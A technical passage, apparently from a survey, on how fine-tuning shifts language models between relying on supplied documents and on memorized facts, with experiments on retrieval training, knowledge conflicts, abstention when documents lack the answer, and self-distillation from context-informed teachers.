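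They trained an ordinary model of each size on the same text without lookups. They tested the lookup models with the database on and off. In one test, the model fills in a missing word in a factual statement. The other test is FActScore on biographies.

| Size (million weights) | Missing word: ordinary model | Missing word: database on | Missing word: database off | Biographies: ordinary model | Biographies: database on | Biographies: database off |
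|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **124** | 41.2% | 54.6% | 32.0% | 10.7% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| **176** | 46.3% | 54.1% | 34.9% | 10.1% | 30.6% | 11.3% |
| **355** | 44.9% | 58.7% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| **382** | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |

With the database off, every lookup model scored 8.5 to 13.5 points lower on the missing words than its ordinary counterpart. This is clear context dependence, and the gaps are larger than in most of the fine-tuning experiments. The results on the biographies are less clear, because the two smallest lookup models scored higher than the ordinary models even without the database.

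The contrast with NVIDIA's model is probably partly due to when retrieval began. That model was trained on over a trillion tokens before it retrieved anything, while the lookup models had the database from the start and had no other chance to learn the facts it held. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) likewise finds that the value of retrieval depends on a model's size and how much pretraining it has had.

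Depending on a database can be worthwhile if the database is always available. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written queries with vectors taken from inside the model, which let it look up many more kinds of fact. With only 360 million weights and a database, their model roughly matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of SimpleQA. Developers can also correct or delete a fact by changing its database entry, without retraining the model.

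The earlier models weren't cautious about facts they hadn't stored, though. With its database off, the 382-million-weight model still wrote biographies, and about seven in eight of their claims were unsupported. This isn't quite a fair test of honesty, because the model had no instruction tuning and the prompt ended with the person's name and "is", which encourages a model to complete the sentence rather than decline.

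A failed lookup would be a better test. In the biography task, if the database has no entry close enough to the query, the software inserts the word "unknown" and the model continues from there. Zhao and colleagues hadn't trained their models on such cases, so the models weren't taught to leave out the birth year or state that it was missing.

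## When the supplied context repeats what the model already knows

Much of the supplied text in ordinary instruction data repeats facts from pretraining, unlike the lookup models' database. For example, a model given a note with Darwin's birth year, 1809, could have recalled the year without it. Training on examples like this can make a model rely less on its context.

### Reliance that rises and then falls

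In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured how models' reliance on supplied documents changes during instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 steps, they gave the model documents that contradict well-known facts and counted how often it answered from the document. In one passage, the Afghan government moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, so "Herat" counts as an answer from the document.

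When Llama 2 trained on TULU, the share of answers taken from the document rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets. The average score on four standard tests of math, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving throughout, so a developer watching only those tests would not have noticed the fall. Even the reading test, SQuAD, wouldn't reveal it, because its passages agree with the facts.

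The fall often began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so overfitting doesn't explain it. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the fall.

Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to look for the cause. They removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals, and the model still relied less and less on documents about capitals. It had shifted toward recall in general, even of facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Reliance on the supplied text also fell when they kept only the 30% or so of examples that come with supporting text, and even when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

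The effect depended on whether the model needed the context. For each example, the researchers measured the loss on the answer with the context removed. A low loss means the model could have produced most of the answer without the context. When they dropped the 25% of examples with the lowest loss, reliance on context barely fell on Alpaca and didn't fall on SQuAD. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the reason, since reliance normally starts to fall so early in training. But the model trained on the filtered Alpaca data did worse on the standard tests, so the dropped examples were still useful.

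### One example that needs the note and one that doesn't

Suppose a model trains on two questions, one about Varnholt's birth year and one about Darwin's, each with a note that contains the year. The model divides its attention between the note and the person's name. If a is the share that goes to the note, the correct year gets the score

a · n + (1 − a) · m

where n is how strongly the note suggests the year and m is how strongly the name does, through memory. Let 99 other years have a score of zero. Training then pushes a up or down by an amount proportional to

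(1 − p) · (n − m)

where p is the probability of the correct year. Let n be 6 for both notes, and let m be 0 for Varnholt, whom the model doesn't know, and 14 for Darwin.

| Attention on the note | Probability of 1887 | Varnholt's push toward the note | Probability of 1809 | Darwin's push toward memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 3% | 5.8 | over 99.9% | 0.003 |
| **99%** | 79% | 1.2 | 82% | 1.5 |

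At first the model gets Varnholt wrong and Darwin right, so nearly all the training signal comes from Varnholt and shifts the model's attention to the note. Once the model reads the note well, it has less left to learn from Varnholt. It has also become less certain of Darwin's year, because it now reads the year from the note instead of recalling it. The stronger training signal now moves the model back toward using its memory.

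Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in a one-layer transformer over two training steps, given a suitable learning rate. With a small learning rate, attention in the example above would instead climb to about 97% and stay there, because the two pushes balance.

For the fall to last, something else has to change, and another of their results suggests that it is the link between the name and the answer, which training also strengthens. A note weakens the training signal to store 1887, but some loss remains, so the model may slowly store it anyway. Once Varnholt's name gives 1887 a score of 6, her note is redundant too, so n − m is zero and only Darwin's push is left.

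### Marking the examples that depend on the context

Instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of its context even when nothing contradicts that context. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* reports tests of eight open models, in which researchers hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked about it. Most of the instruction-tuned versions made more errors than the pretrained ones. Errors fell again when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, so the models still had the ability. With the markers in place, the models attended less to the user's text. The researchers suspect that this happens because the training data includes answers the model could produce without using that text.

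To find answers that depended on the user's text, the researchers ran the training data through a small model, TinyLlama. For each answer token, they added up the attention that each head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) gave to the user's messages, and kept the largest total. They counted an example as context-dependent if these totals averaged above 0.6. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM qualified. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. WizardLM's is 34% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.8. Attention is also a less precise measure of context dependence than the loss without context, since a model may attend to a note about Darwin even when it could answer without it.

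The researchers then added a special indicator token to the end of each context-dependent instruction before fine-tuning. A user who wants the model to focus on a document can add the same token to a question. Using the token raised accuracy on SQuAD by an average of 1.6 points across three models and three datasets. The largest benefit was on the hidden-sentence test, where Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT recovered 70% of the keywords instead of 34%.

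GPT-4's rating of the same model's general answers fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The average rating over all nine combinations didn't change, so the drop may not be typical. The researchers included the indicator in every test, even for general questions where a user would have no reason to add it. They removed refusals from two of the three datasets, so the experiment can't show how an indicator affects whether a model declines to answer.

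### Training on documents that contradict memory

An older remedy is to train on passages edited so that the remembered answer is wrong. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. In one example, the edited passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917, and "Taiwan" becomes the correct answer. Answering "Germany" from memory now raises the loss, so the model has to take its answer from the passage.

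They measured reliance on memory as

original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

on altered versions of questions that the model had answered correctly. For a T5 model trained on real search queries with retrieved passages, this ratio was 29.5% on its own training questions. Adding altered examples, equal to a quarter of the training set, cut it to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered new questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% where the answer had never appeared in training. On the training questions themselves, where memorized answers help, it fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

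Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained models to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their memory, and to answer from memory when the document was irrelevant or missing. For answers from memory, the training target was the pretrained model's own answer, even if it was wrong. The targets also named their source, as in "The Rolling Stones (from context)".

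After this training, PaLM 540B followed false documents 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the benefit didn't require training on false documents. When Li and colleagues only cleaned up training examples whose answers didn't follow from the passage, PaLM 62B went from following 15% of false documents to following 52%. PaLM 540B also didn't memorize the false answers. Without documents, it gave them 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training.

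The remedy doesn't carry over well to other kinds of conflict. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages to Alpaca, the model relied more on biographies with changed details, which resemble the added data. But it got no better at following an instruction to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and its SQuAD accuracy dropped from 76% to 62%. A model that had learned to copy from passages should do well on SQuAD, so this one may have learned to avoid answers it remembered.

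Researchers still build data this way. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) offers 99,094 automatically altered examples for training models to follow their documents.

### Judgment or obedience

A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the document, but this doesn't show it can tell when a document deserves trust. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for example, uses a small classifier to detect, from a model's hidden states, whether a statement conflicts with what the model has stored. It then trains the model to give conflicting statements more attention. On one set of questions with altered documents, where the document's answer counted as correct, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. A developer could use the same classifier to warn the user about the conflict, which would be more honest.

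Following the supplied document lowers accuracy when the document is wrong. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of questions correctly from memory but only 42.0% with a misleading document, even though it was instructed to put the truth first and be skeptical of the context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports similar behavior in three small models without further training. When these models were given a misleading passage and still answered, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted name and only 4.3% were correct answers from memory. More training on false documents could easily make models like these less accurate.

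In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model when to override its memory. For example, if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy, but if New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France. They trained small transformers on invented facts with the same structure, then fine-tuned them on such counterfactual questions. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, but they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, even though these made up a third of the fine-tuning data.

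Mixing the same questions into pretraining brought accuracy close to 100% even on the hardest type, so the models could make the distinction. Among larger models, fine-tuning on 160 examples made GPT-4o better at ignoring irrelevant premises but made Llama 3.1 8B worse at it.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, trained models more directly to judge when to trust context. Their test has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant one. The flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers without a hint that become wrong with the misleading hint. It was 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35.0% for Qwen3-4B.

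They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a correct response over one that followed the misleading hint, with equal numbers of all four versions in the training data. Qwen3-4B's flip rate fell to 16.3% with no loss of accuracy on the other three versions. The balance seems to matter, because when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on misleading hints alone, its accuracy with correct hints fell sharply.

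This is better evidence of judgment than a high score on false documents, but it has limits. The model could already answer the training questions without a hint, so it could have satisfied the training by ignoring every hint. Its steady accuracy with correct hints suggests that it didn't. Many of the test questions also involve math or reasoning, where a model can check a hint by working out the answer. It can't work out Varnholt's birth year, so if the only note says 1901, it has no basis for doubting that year and can at most say that it comes from the note.

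### Whether the weights lacked the information

These results seem to conflict with those of Uzunoglu and colleagues and of *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, where training with relevant documents made models rely on them more. Part of the disagreement arises because Goyal and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier peak, while the other two studies compared finished models trained on different inputs. In the TULU run, Llama 2 ended at about 35%, below its peak but still slightly above the 30% it started with. A model can therefore come to rely on context less late in training and still rely on it more than it did at the start.

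The rest may depend on whether the context held information the weights lacked. It often did in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B needed the supporting sentences to answer at least a fifth of the questions, so the data contained many examples like Varnholt in the two-example model.

The context must also reliably contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the search system was during training, the more the model later answered from memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models trained with several passages and a good search system rarely answered from memory, with ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites 2025 work in which models preferred memory for facts they were confident about and context for new ones.

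The data that Lee and colleagues used fits this account less well. They describe its answers as close to what the models already knew, yet training with documents still made the models rely more on the documents. One could test the account by sorting their 29,000 examples by loss without documents, then training one model on the high-loss half and another on the low-loss half, both with documents. If the account is right, the model trained on the high-loss half should depend more on its documents and do worse without them.

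Notes would have to be sorted separately for each model, since one that is essential for a small model may be redundant for a large one. This could be why Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory. With the same training data, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

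## Training on documents that sometimes lack the answer

A search for Edda Varnholt's birth year may return only an article on her plant collection. A model trained only on documents that contain the answer has had no practice with such cases. Developers can add them to the training data and train the model either to give the correct year, 1887, so that it learns to answer from memory when the documents don't contain the answer, or to say "I don't know".

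In the original SQuAD reading test, every passage contains the answer, so a model trained on it learns to pick a phrase from whatever passage it gets. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) added questions that the passage doesn't answer and that the model should decline to answer. DisentQA (2022) trained models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. When the passage was random or empty, the correct passage-based answer was "unanswerable", and the model could still answer from memory. Most later methods train for a single answer, so they must train the model either to decline or to answer from memory when the passage lacks the answer.

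### Answering from memory

RAFT (2024) trains a model to answer questions in a specialized field. In most training examples, the document with the answer appears among several distracting ones. The other examples contain only distracting documents, but the target is still the correct answer.

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, measured the effect of including training examples that lack the evidence. They adapted Qwen3-4B to medicine, science and computer science. The model wrote its own questions from passages in each field, and a search system retrieved five passages per question. In medicine, those five included the question's source passage only 48% of the time. SimRAG, an existing method, discards questions whose source passage was not retrieved. This is meant to keep the training data clean, but it also removes the examples in which the documents lack the answer.

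TriageRAG keeps some questions for which the search found no evidence. The model first answers every question four times without passages and four times with them. If it gets at least three of the four right without passages, the question counts as known. The remaining questions are sorted by whether the search found the evidence and, if so, whether the model used it correctly. About a fifth of the training examples are questions that the model doesn't reliably know and for which the search found no evidence. In these examples, the model is given the unhelpful passages and trained to produce the correct answer.

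Varshney and Yadav compared this with several other ways of choosing examples from the same pool. Every model below, except in the first row, had five retrieved passages per test question.

| Qwen3-4B | Training examples without evidence | Computer science | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model, no passages** | – | 68.0% | 87.4% | 52.3% |
| **Original model** | – | 63.6% | 85.3% | 61.7% |
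| **After general training with passages** | – | 61.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% |
| **SimRAG** | 0% | 61.8% | 85.7% | 63.7% |
| **TriageRAG with the evidence put back** | 1–2% | 61.9% | 84.3% | 63.7% |
| **Random choice of questions** | 10–46% | 67.6% | 87.5% | 64.2% |
| **RAFT-style mixture** | 19–20% | 67.3% | not run | 64.1% |
| **TriageRAG** | 21–22% | 68.2% | 87.6% | 64.8% |

In computer science and science, the retrieved passages made the original model less accurate. Further training on passages that nearly always contained the answer didn't fix this. Training on mixtures in which at least 10% of examples lacked the evidence brought accuracy to within a point of the original model's accuracy without passages, or slightly above it. In medicine, the passages helped even the original model, mostly on two sets of questions about published research, and every trained model was more accurate than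 the original model had been without passages.

In the cleanest comparison, Varshney and Yadav trained another version of TriageRAG with the same answers and the same method for choosing questions, but inserted the source passage wherever the search had missed it. Averaged over three training runs, this version scored 5.8 points lower than the original in computer science, 2.9 lower in science and 1.1 lower in medicine. Giving the model better documents in training made it worse at handling the documents it got later. This fits Uzunoglu and colleagues' finding that models trained with only relevant sentences were the easiest to mislead.

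The 10% figure isn't a reliable rule. When the researchers repeated the computer science experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, training on the random mixture still left accuracy without passages 2 points below the original model's (67.8% against 69.8%), and only TriageRAG closed the gap. Too many examples without evidence may also do harm. In medicine, 46% of the examples in the random mixture lacked evidence, and accuracy on PubMedQA, where the passages help most, was on average 3.5 points lower than before this training.

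### What this teaches about unknown facts

One of the medical training questions asks for a rare complication after a kidney transplant. The model answered incorrectly all four times without passages, and the search returned articles on other complications. The training target was still "iliac artery stenosis". Examples like this increased errors in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The model may learn to rely on its memory when the documents lack the answer, but it may also learn to make something up.

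The tests couldn't distinguish between these. All of them used multiple-choice or yes/no questions (some with a "maybe" option), so guessing carried no penalty. Varshney and Yadav acknowledge that their method teaches the model to answer rather than decline, and that they didn't test it on unanswerable questions.

A safer mixture might use only questions that the model already knows, paired with passages that don't help. The model would practice recalling Darwin's birth year next to an irrelevant article, without having to state a year for Varnholt. There would be enough such questions in medicine. The search missed the evidence for about 47% of the 40,540 questions, including 29% of the total that the model also didn't reliably know. That leaves about 7,000 that it did know, and TriageRAG used only 2,400 examples of missing evidence per round. If accuracy recovered just as well with this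 mixture, teaching the model to answer unknown questions would be an unnecessary risk.

### Declining when the documents are no help

Trust-Align (2025) uses preference training to teach a model to answer only from the retrieved documents and to decline if they don't contain the answer.

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested two Trust-Align models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. For each question, a search system supplied five passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. The copy contains the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game, such as copper horse armor, so the search finds only related pages, for example on iron and gold horse armor. A model declines correctly if it says that it lacks the information. It gets no credit for saying that copper horse armor doesn't exist, because it has no evidence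 for that.

They also tested Abstain-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. Its training included no retrieved documents.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| **Trust-Align 3B** | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt** | 75.7% | 75.9% | not reported |
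| **Abstain-R1 3B** | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| **Trust-Align 7B** | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

(The approximate attempt rates follow from dividing each model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.)

Trust-Align made both models decline about 89% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined more than half of the answerable ones, and their accuracy fell by more than half. When they did answer, they were about as accurate as the original models. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, on which the original Qwen2.5-3B had scored 43.2%.

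A model trained this way stops using facts stored in its weights partly because the training target depends only on the documents. If the documents don't give Darwin's birth year, the target is to decline, whether or not the model could produce 1809 without them. The stored facts never help the model predict the target, so it learns to ignore them.

But this can explain only a small part of the false declines in this test. The search found the key passage for 91% of the answerable questions and missed it for only 63. At least 332 of the smaller model's 395 false declines therefore happened with the key passage in the input. The models may have learned too strict a standard for when a document answers a question. For example, one question is how a panda's main and hidden genes determine whether it is playful. To answer it, the model has to apply the wiki's rule for dominant and recessive genes.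 If the model answers only what a passage states outright, it will decline.

An instruction can have a similar effect without training. Thakur and colleagues told six open models to answer only from the supplied passage. Across nine configurations, the models declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of answerable questions. Many of the extra declines are unsurprising, because each question came with a single passage, which was the right one only 46% of the time.

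### A better judge or just a more reluctant one

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved all three models along the trade-off between declining to answer and attempting an answer, but not beyond it. They drew the trade-off from the best combinations that 40 other model configurations achieved. Many of those models are much larger, so a model with 3 billion weights could improve a lot and still not beat them. Comparing each model with itself before fine-tuning is more informative.

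Trust-Align did badly by that comparison. The smaller model's declines rose by about 54 points on both unanswerable and answerable questions, so it didn't get better at telling the two apart. The larger model's declines rose by 33 points on the unanswerable questions and 53 on the answerable ones. However, Trust-Align trains models for a setting where only answers supported by the documents count, while this benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

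Abstain-R1 did better, though much of its advantage comes from its prompt, which by itself raised the original model's correct declines from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training then added 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3, which is some evidence of better judgment. Abstain-R1 also shows that a model can learn to decline in training without documents and still decline when documents are present. Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether a model that learns to decline with documents still declines without them, which matters more for an assistant whose search sometimes fails completely.

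### Rewarding the judgment about the evidence

A model can also say that the evidence is missing and then answer from memory. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model first states whether the documents are sufficient. If they are, it quotes the supporting sentences and answers. Otherwise, it says it is relying on its own knowledge and can add a best guess.

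A response earns 0.5 points for the right format and another point for correctly judging whether the documents are sufficient. When they are, it can earn more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. A guess from memory earns nothing, even if it is correct. If the model misjudges the documents, it keeps only the 0.5 points, even if its answer is right.

A model could learn to recognize insufficient documents by their length or topic. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues retrieved documents with several search methods and split the examples in half. They made sure that the supporting passages were present in one half, and in the other they replaced them with the same number of distracting ones.

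Two models were tested on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Each table cell shows the result before and after training.

| Model and test | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: missing evidence acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, QASPER** | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| **Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA** | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
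| **Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER** | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA** | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

Only Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA improved on both measures. On QASPER, both models acknowledged missing evidence far more often and lost at most 4.6 points on the answerable questions, a much better result than if they had simply declined more often. Llama on HotpotQA went from declining too often to answering too often, but it gained more on the answerable questions than it lost on the unanswerable ones.

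These comparisons are imperfect because the original models saw three solved examples in the prompt while the trained ones saw none, and each result comes from a single training run. The advantage over Trust-Align is still large. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B on Trust-Align's data, it declined 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones.

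A warning followed by a guess is arguably the most useful response to the Varnholt question, as long as the user reads the warning. But training doesn't score the guess, so the model gets the same reward whether it recalls the right year or invents one. Zhao and colleagues left the guess unscored so that the model would not rely on memorized answers. Their test doesn't check whether the guess is right either, so the model could get worse at answering from memory without any change in its test score.

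### Separating known facts from unknown ones

Unlike the methods described so far, *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) bases its target on both the documents and the model's own knowledge. The table shows how the targets differ when the documents don't contain the answer.

| Method | The model knows the answer (Darwin) | The model doesn't know it (Varnholt) |
|---|---|---|
| **RAFT and TriageRAG** | 1809 | 1887 |
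| **Trust-Align** | Decline | Decline |
| **GRACE** | Warning and an unscored guess | Warning and an unscored guess |
| **ERA** | 1809 | "I don't know" |

ERA's training targets come closest to honesty as defined earlier. Shin and colleagues test what a model knows by asking it each question ten times without documents, and they count an answer as known only if the model is right every time. In the preference training that follows, if the documents lack the answer and the model doesn't know it, the preferred response is "I don't know". The rejected responses include even the correct answer, so the model learns not to say 1887 when it would only be guessing.

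They also give some examples more weight. Two small added layers predict which situation an example belongs to, one from the question alone and the other from the question and the documents. Each layer divides its prediction between S (the documents contain the answer), U (they don't) and a remainder u for uncertainty. The disagreement between the two layers is

κ = S_question · U_documents + U_question · S_documents

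and the weight of the example in preference training is

1 + κ · (1 − u_documents)

Suppose the layer that reads only the question puts 0.8 on S and 0.1 on U, and the layer that also reads the documents puts 0.1 on S and 0.7 on U. Then κ is 0.57, u for the second layer is 0.2, and the example counts about 1.46 times as much as one with no disagreement. The first layer doesn't receive the documents, so it can only predict from the question whether they contain the answer. A high κ, which Shin and colleagues call a measure of conflict between memory and documents, may therefore just mean that the search results were unusually poor.

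The strongest comparison is with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that also sorts examples by what the model and the documents contain. Each cell gives the result for Divide-Then-Align first and ERA second.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable from memory or documents: correct** | 49.0% → 53.7% | 43.6% → 62.2% |
| **Known, with unhelpful documents: correct** | 51.0% → 50.4% | 38.0% → 60.6% |
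| **Unanswerable: declined** | 59.6% → 75.9% | 47.6% → 40.8% |

ERA improved both answering and declining with Llama. Qwen trained with ERA answered many more questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, so part of the change is that it tries to answer more often. On questions about events from Wikipedia's yearly pages, which were not in the training data, Divide-Then-Align declined far too often, and ERA answered much better.

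The middle row, which covers questions the model had answered correctly ten times out of ten without documents, is more worrying. With unhelpful documents in the input, the ERA-trained models got only 50% and 61% of these questions right. Declining to answer probably isn't the main cause for Llama. When Shin and colleagues skipped this training and only prompted Llama to check its own answers, it declined almost nothing and still got just 55% right. Irrelevant documents seem to interfere with recall even of very familiar facts, and training on the right target did little to fix that in Llama.

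The ten-out-of-ten standard also has a drawback. A model that recalls a fact nine times out of ten counts as not knowing it, so ERA trains it to decline if the documents don't help. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, criticize an earlier method with a similar standard. They searched the public pretraining data of Pythia, an open model, and found the answers to 94.7% of the questions that the method had labeled unanswerable. A model doesn't necessarily store everything in its training data, so this figure overstates what Pythia could recall. Still, it suggests that many "unknown" facts are ones that a model recalls unreliably.

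Their own system leaves the decision whether to answer to a separate classifier. The system searches the pretraining data for each question, and the classifier checks whether any retrieved document is sufficient to answer it. If none is, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, a second model answers using the first sufficient document. This second model trains only on documents that contain the answer and never has to learn when to decline. The drawback is that the system declines whenever the search fails, even on a question as easy as Darwin's birth year.

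### With no documents at all

None of these experiments shows how often a model trained to decline when given unhelpful documents would decline when given none. Thakur and colleagues report results for Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 only with retrieved passages, and the main tests of GRACE and ERA always supplied passages. ERA's extra layer receives the question alone during training, but only to predict the type of example. Varshney and Yadav asked their medical model questions without passages between rounds of training. The share it could answer correctly rose from 40.9% to 45.2% over three rounds, so this training didn't reduce its recall overall. But these questions came from the same pool as the training examples, and the check didn't measure how often the model declined.

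Results from models without this special training suggest that they behave very differently when their documents lack the answer than when they have no documents. Thakur and colleagues ran 27 models on the *Minecraft* questions, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 40 configurations in total. On average, they correctly declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions with no documents and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. They also attempted more of the answerable questions when they had passages (97.3% against 90.6%), so the passages didn't just make them more cautious. With no documents, Llama 3.3 70B said that copper horse armor gives 8 armor points, when the real number is 4. With passages about other kinds of armor, it declined to answer.

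Denials that the thing in question exists were also more common without documents, making up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions, compared with 13.8% with documents. Documents didn't always prevent them. Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" even though its input included pages on other kinds of horse armor. Reasoning before answering made denials more common. In 13 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, turning it on lowered the rate of correct declines without documents by an average of 14 points, and more than half of the lost declines became denials.

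More searching didn't help either. When the models could use up to two more rounds of retrieval, the rate of correct declines fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly declined a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the wiki copy was made. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

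A passage closely related to the question, such as a list of horse armor that omits copper, may help a model notice that the answer is missing. A model that learns to decline from such examples might then need a similar passage in order to decline. A simple test would be to run the Trust-Align models on the same 1,000 questions without documents. If they have learned to decline unless a passage states the answer, they should decline nearly every question, including those they could answer from memory. They may go back to guessing if they have instead learned to recognize unhelpful passages.

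## Context shown to the teacher model but not to the student

Developers can also show the context only to a teacher model and train a student model to imitate the teacher. Lin and colleagues used a simple form of this when they trained on biographies written from retrieved documents. In newer methods, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Researchers call the teacher's extra material privileged context. In most of their studies, this material is a worked solution to a math problem, so the results apply only indirectly to facts like Varnholt's birth year.

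### One model in two roles

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model with different inputs. For the Varnholt question, the student gets only the question x and writes an answer y. The teacher gets the question and the biographical note c, and then goes through the student's answer token by token. At each position t, both give probabilities for the next token:

p_t = P(next token | x, y so far)

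q_t = P(next token | x, c, y so far)

Training then lowers

L = average over y of Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t)

where KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p · log(p / q) over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, so only the student's change. If the student has written "Varnholt was born in", the teacher puts most of its probability on 1887, and the loss pushes the student toward 1887 as well.

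This version, called reverse KL, mainly penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Some methods instead use forward KL, KL(q_t ‖ p_t), which mainly penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

### False beliefs from an informed expert

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what can go wrong when a model imitates an expert who has information the model lacks. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that leave out this knowledge. In them, the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time.

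When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, which is the best it can do. But then it expects the prize with certainty, because in its training data the choice of box always revealed where the prize was. The correct probability is 50%:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks a choice made without the expert's information, so the choice is not evidence of where the prize is. In a simulated game with five slot machines, a model that treated its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong machine.

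Ortega and colleagues point out that language models have the same problem, since their own output becomes part of their input. A model that has guessed "born in 1902" may then treat 1902 as fact and describe the schooling of someone born that year.

Their remedy is to let the model choose its own actions in training and have the expert show what the expert would have done at each point. Self-distillation is similar because the teacher responds to the student's own words. After a wrong "1902", a teacher with the note might favor a correction, which would train the student to treat its own answers as possibly wrong. But the student still lacks the note, so its first answer remains a guess.

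### The average of several teachers

In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that if the student can't tell which context the teacher has, its best probabilities under forward KL are the teacher's average over the possible contexts. This is similar to Gao's argument about imitating a better-informed person. The best student's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, is at least as high as the teacher's average entropy.

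In a made-up example, the note is equally likely to say 1887 or 1878, and the student can't tell which. The last row gives the best student under reverse KL, whose probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities under the two notes.

| | 1887 | 1878 | "I don't know" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student before training** | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.37 |
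| **Teacher whose note says 1887** | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 |
| **Teacher whose note says 1878** | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.16 |
| **Best student, forward KL** | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.07 |
| **Best student, reverse KL** | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 1.23 |

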